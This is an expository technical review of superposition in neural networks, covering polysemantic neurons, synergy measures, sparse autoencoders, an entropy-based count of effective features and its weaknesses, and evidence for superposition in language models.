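### Rotation without superposition

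Suppose a layer of two neurons represents the same two independent features as before, dog (A) and car (B). At first, neuron 1 responds only to dogs and neuron 2 only to cars. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, the activity of neuron 1 becomes A − B and that of neuron 2 becomes A + B, apart from a constant factor. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and adding and subtracting the activities recovers both features exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues use this kind of rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) to show that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition.

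The layer carries 2 bits about the two features before and after the rotation, but the atoms change. With the dog as target and the two neurons as sources, a direct calculation gives:

| Neurons | Measure | Redundant | Unique to neuron 1 | Unique to neuron 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | I_min, MMI, Bertschinger's and Ince's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Before rotation | Shared exclusions (I_sx) | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
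| After rotation | I_min, MMI and Bertschinger's | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After rotation | Ince's and I_sx | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rotation creates half a bit of synergy under three measures and removes 0.415 bits under I_sx, but neither change is related to superposition.

Polysemantic neurons have other causes. As mentioned earlier, Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights assign several features to one neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise during training preserves this arrangement. Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout can make neurons polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them.

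Observers can also find patterns where there are none. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed people the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT. People found a common pattern in 80% of these sets and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences.

### Superposition without synergy

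Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features cannot all avoid overlapping. In the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each one back to a chosen accuracy. One of their examples has three directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose each picture contains at most one of the features A, B and C:

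| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The decoder measures how far the activity points in each feature's direction and replaces negative values with zero. For a picture with feature A, the three values are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The decoder therefore recovers all three features exactly from two neurons.

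Under any measure without negative atoms, the two neurons have zero synergy about each feature, even though neither can represent all three features by itself. Neuron 1 has an activity of 1 only when A is present, and neuron 2 has a different activity for B and for C. If the four cases are equally likely, each feature has 0.811 bits of entropy, and one of the neurons provides all of it, so the other can add nothing.

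If the three features are instead independent and each is present half of the time, a picture with all three produces no activity in either neuron, so no decoder can distinguish it from an empty picture. Synergy about A is still zero, and for B and C it is between 0 and 0.25 bits, depending on the redundancy measure. The rotated pair had up to 0.5 bits of synergy without any superposition, so synergy can't be used to detect superposition.

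### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activity *x* of a layer, a list of *N* numbers, and turns it into a longer list *z* of numbers that cannot be negative. It then tries to rebuild *x* as a sum of learned directions **d**ᵢ:

*z* = ReLU(W*x* + *b*),  *x̂* = Σ *z*ᵢ **d**ᵢ,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights W, the offsets *b* and the directions to minimise

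‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises the total size of *z*, which pushes the SAE to describe each input with only a few directions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The calculation uses no labels. The idea predates its use on language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding.

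Researchers call the set of learned directions a "dictionary". They often call the entries of *z* "features", but Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because it takes further evidence to show that the model itself represents these features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text.

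To label a latent afterwards, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly, proposed a description and asked another language model to rate how well the description fitted. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, so the size of a dictionary is not a count of the model's features.

In principle, SAEs also solve the problem of rotation. Rotating a layer's activity and the learned directions together changes neither term of the training objective, so the rotated layer has the same latents, active on the same inputs.

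### Effective features per neuron

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use an SAE to measure superposition. They run many inputs through the network and calculate each latent's share of the total activity:

*p*ᵢ = total activity of latent *i* / total activity of all latents.

The number of effective features is F = e^H(*p*), with the entropy H in natural units, or 2^H(*p*) with the entropy in bits. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition:

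ψ = F / *N*.

F is the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy as the observed latents. For example, three latents with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so F = 2^1.5 = 2.83. If the layer has two neurons, ψ = 2.83/2 = 1.41. With equal shares, F would be 3, and if one latent had all the activity, F would be 1. Ecologists use the same formula to count species, giving rare ones less weight. Token entropy computes entropy the same way, but from a neuron's activity across tokens.

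Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. On this interpretation, a layer with ψ above 1 must have interference, which is how they define superposition.

The validation used 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had introduced, each of which passed 20 features through 5 neurons. The SAE values correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. This is good evidence that the SAE preserves the networks' ranking, but it doesn't show that superposition begins at ψ = 1, because the correlation would be the same if every SAE value were twice as large.

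The size of the dictionary could also affect the count. To test this, the researchers used a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ = 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to the SAE splitting features into ever finer pieces. With λ = 10, the SAE suppressed the features entirely. They therefore recommend comparing only networks analysed with the same settings.

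### What the count shows in trained networks

Dropout reduced F by up to half on the same kind of task, with the sharpest drop in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that copies of important features take up room that other features would have used. This fits the higher redundancy that Proca and colleagues found after training with dropout. If Bereska and colleagues are right, dropout reduces superposition even though it can make neurons more polysemantic.

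Algorithmic tasks produced no superposition. The researchers studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, including some whose weights were compiled from a written program. The compiled network for reversal had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As the researchers compressed it, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped. Further compression reduced F and eventually ruined the network's performance. The researchers suggest that these tasks keep most features active on every input, so the features cannot share dimensions. This is the best evidence that ψ = 1 can be a real limit, though only for features that are active most of the time.

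In a network learning addition with remainders, F fell sharply at the same time as grokking, which Clauw and colleagues had tracked with the O-information. F also had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of model complexity. However, the data came from a single training run, and two quantities that both decline over a run tend to correlate even if they measure different things.

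Pythia-70M, a small language model, had the most effective features in its feed-forward layers and the fewest in its attention layers. The count peaked in an early feed-forward layer, where 21,000 of the SAE's 32,768 latents were active at least once. The paper gives F for this layer as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a caption. *N* is 512, the width of the output that the layer adds to the residual stream, so ψ is about 11 or about 20. Here ψ is the number of features per dimension, because the coordinates of that output are not neurons.

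### Two regimes under adversarial training

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If many feature directions overlap with one output, an attacker can shift that output a long way by changing each of them slightly. If so, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers of various sizes, using tasks with two to ten classes.

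Adversarial training increased F to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with only 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while F in the deep layers rose to as much as four times its original value.

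The researchers call these two regimes abundance and scarcity. They propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop features. They acknowledge exceptions, including networks in which mild adversarial training increased F and stronger training reduced it.

Most of these results are ratios to the count without adversarial training. In a wide layer, F can double and still be smaller than *N*. By the paper's definition, such a layer is not in superposition at either count. The results therefore show that networks can become more robust while their number of effective features grows, but not that the networks are in superposition when this happens.

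Another concern is that Bereska and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for all the classifiers. If adversarial training doubled all the activity in a layer, the reconstruction error would grow fourfold and the penalty only twofold, which has the same effect as halving λ. F could then change even if the features did not. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the activity before training their SAEs and note that their value of λ only makes sense with this rescaling. Bereska and colleagues describe no such step.

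Shi and colleagues compare these findings with work by Gorton and Lewis, who measured superposition differently and found that it decreased under adversarial training in toy models. They conclude that overlapping features can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody knows how often this happens in deep networks.

### From shares to neurons

Bereska and colleagues justify their interpretation of F with Shannon's source coding theorem. According to the theorem, symbols that arrive one at a time with probabilities *p* need about H(*p*) bits each on average, so e^H is the effective size of the alphabet. But transmitting an alphabet of three symbols doesn't take three neurons, since one neuron with three distinguishable levels is enough.

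Features need separate neurons when they vary independently and a linear decoder has to read each one without interference. The number of neurons needed then depends on the number of features, not on their shares of the activity. Suppose one feature accounts for 90% of the activity and ten others for 1% each. F is then 1.74, so a layer of two neurons has ψ = 0.87 and, by this measure, should have no superposition. But eleven features in two neurons must overlap. If every input contains exactly one of them at a fixed strength, a decoder can still tell all eleven apart, so they are in superposition.

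The shares also don't reflect which features are active together, although interference depends on this. Three equally active features in two neurons always give ψ = 1.5. If at most one feature is present at a time, the 120-degree arrangement loses no information, even though ψ = 1.5 is supposed to indicate lossy compression. If each feature is present half of the time, independently of the others, a quarter of all pictures are ambiguous.

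Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats features as independent. They tried to account for features that are active together by analysing the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix. This failed because the matrix has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has neurons, so the method can't count more features than neurons. They propose measuring the mutual information between latents instead.

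Their main reply is that F is a proxy for the complexity of a representation, meant for comparing networks rather than literally counting features. This is reasonable as long as the networks differ only in how many features they represent. But dropout, grokking and adversarial training could all change how strongly features are active and which ones occur together, so even a comparison can be misleading.

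### Errors that come from the autoencoder

The SAE's mistakes also affect F. The best known is splitting, which raises F because one feature is divided among several latents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from only two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a better training score than the best dictionary with two. The training objective can therefore favour splitting even when the data contain no finer structure.

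An SAE whose dictionary is too small may make the opposite mistake and merge features that often occur together, which lowers F.

In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged and reduces the sparsity penalty, so the training objective can reward it. It changes the shares without any change to the model.

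Some inflation occurs without any such mistake. Because a latent cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a feature that can be positive or negative. Suppose two neurons each carry one such feature, independent of the other and symmetric around zero. Four equally active latents then rebuild the layer exactly, so F = 4 and ψ = 2, although the layer has no superposition. Measuring ψ on random activity or in an untrained network would show how much of a result comes from effects like this. Bereska and colleagues report no such comparison for Pythia-70M, where ψ was far above 1.

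### Are the latents the model's own features?

Shi and colleagues collected mixed evidence on this question. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the latents match the underlying features.

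Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping the decoder directions or other parts at their random starting values. Descriptions of these SAEs' latents predicted the latents' activity almost as well as descriptions of ordinary latents did, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90. So an intelligible description is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

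Other tests do show an effect of learning. Makelov and colleagues tried to change GPT-2 small's answers by editing a few latents, and an SAE with random directions did much worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues studied a transformer trained on chess moves, where the state of the board is known. Their best SAEs scored 0.48 at detecting properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on an untrained transformer. But linear decoders trained with labels scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed much of the available information.

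F depends only on the shares, not on the exact directions, so it could be roughly right even when individual latents are not. In some support of this, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity. The others have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details, and F gives less weight to rarely active latents.

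### Has anyone established superposition in a language model?

Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one. The closest evidence from single neurons comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Pythia models and found three neurons whose summed activity singled out one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated word sequences. They interpret this as superposition but do not claim to have found more features than neurons.

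Liu and colleagues measured how the loss of language models falls with width and found an exponent of 0.91, where a theory based on strong superposition predicts 1. But they treated tokens as the features and looked for superposition only in the output layer. Yıldırım (2026) found that enlarging the dictionary for a time-series forecasting transformer changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and concluded that this model does not need superposition.

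Even toy models can be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) built a network with 50 neurons that appeared to calculate 100 different functions of its inputs. Its error per function was below 0.083, the error a network would have if it calculated 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the design had unintentionally mixed some of the other inputs into each correct answer. The network's advantage disappeared when they removed this mixture, even when they started from a network already trained with it.

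Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later trained a similar network on the clean task with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. This network did spread all 100 functions over its 50 neurons, with five to seven for each function. Trained networks can therefore compute in superposition, but a low error alone is not evidence that they do.

Shi and colleagues propose the packing degree, a stricter measure than ψ. It is the number of features that satisfy both parts of their definition, overlap and recovery by a single decoder, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would establish superposition for those features, but they found no trained network for which anyone had reported it. To show a value above 1 for the 512-dimensional output of a Pythia-70M layer, researchers would need a list of more than 512 features, the correct value of each one on every test input,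 and a decoder that recovers them all. This would require the kind of long list of labels that SAEs were supposed to avoid.
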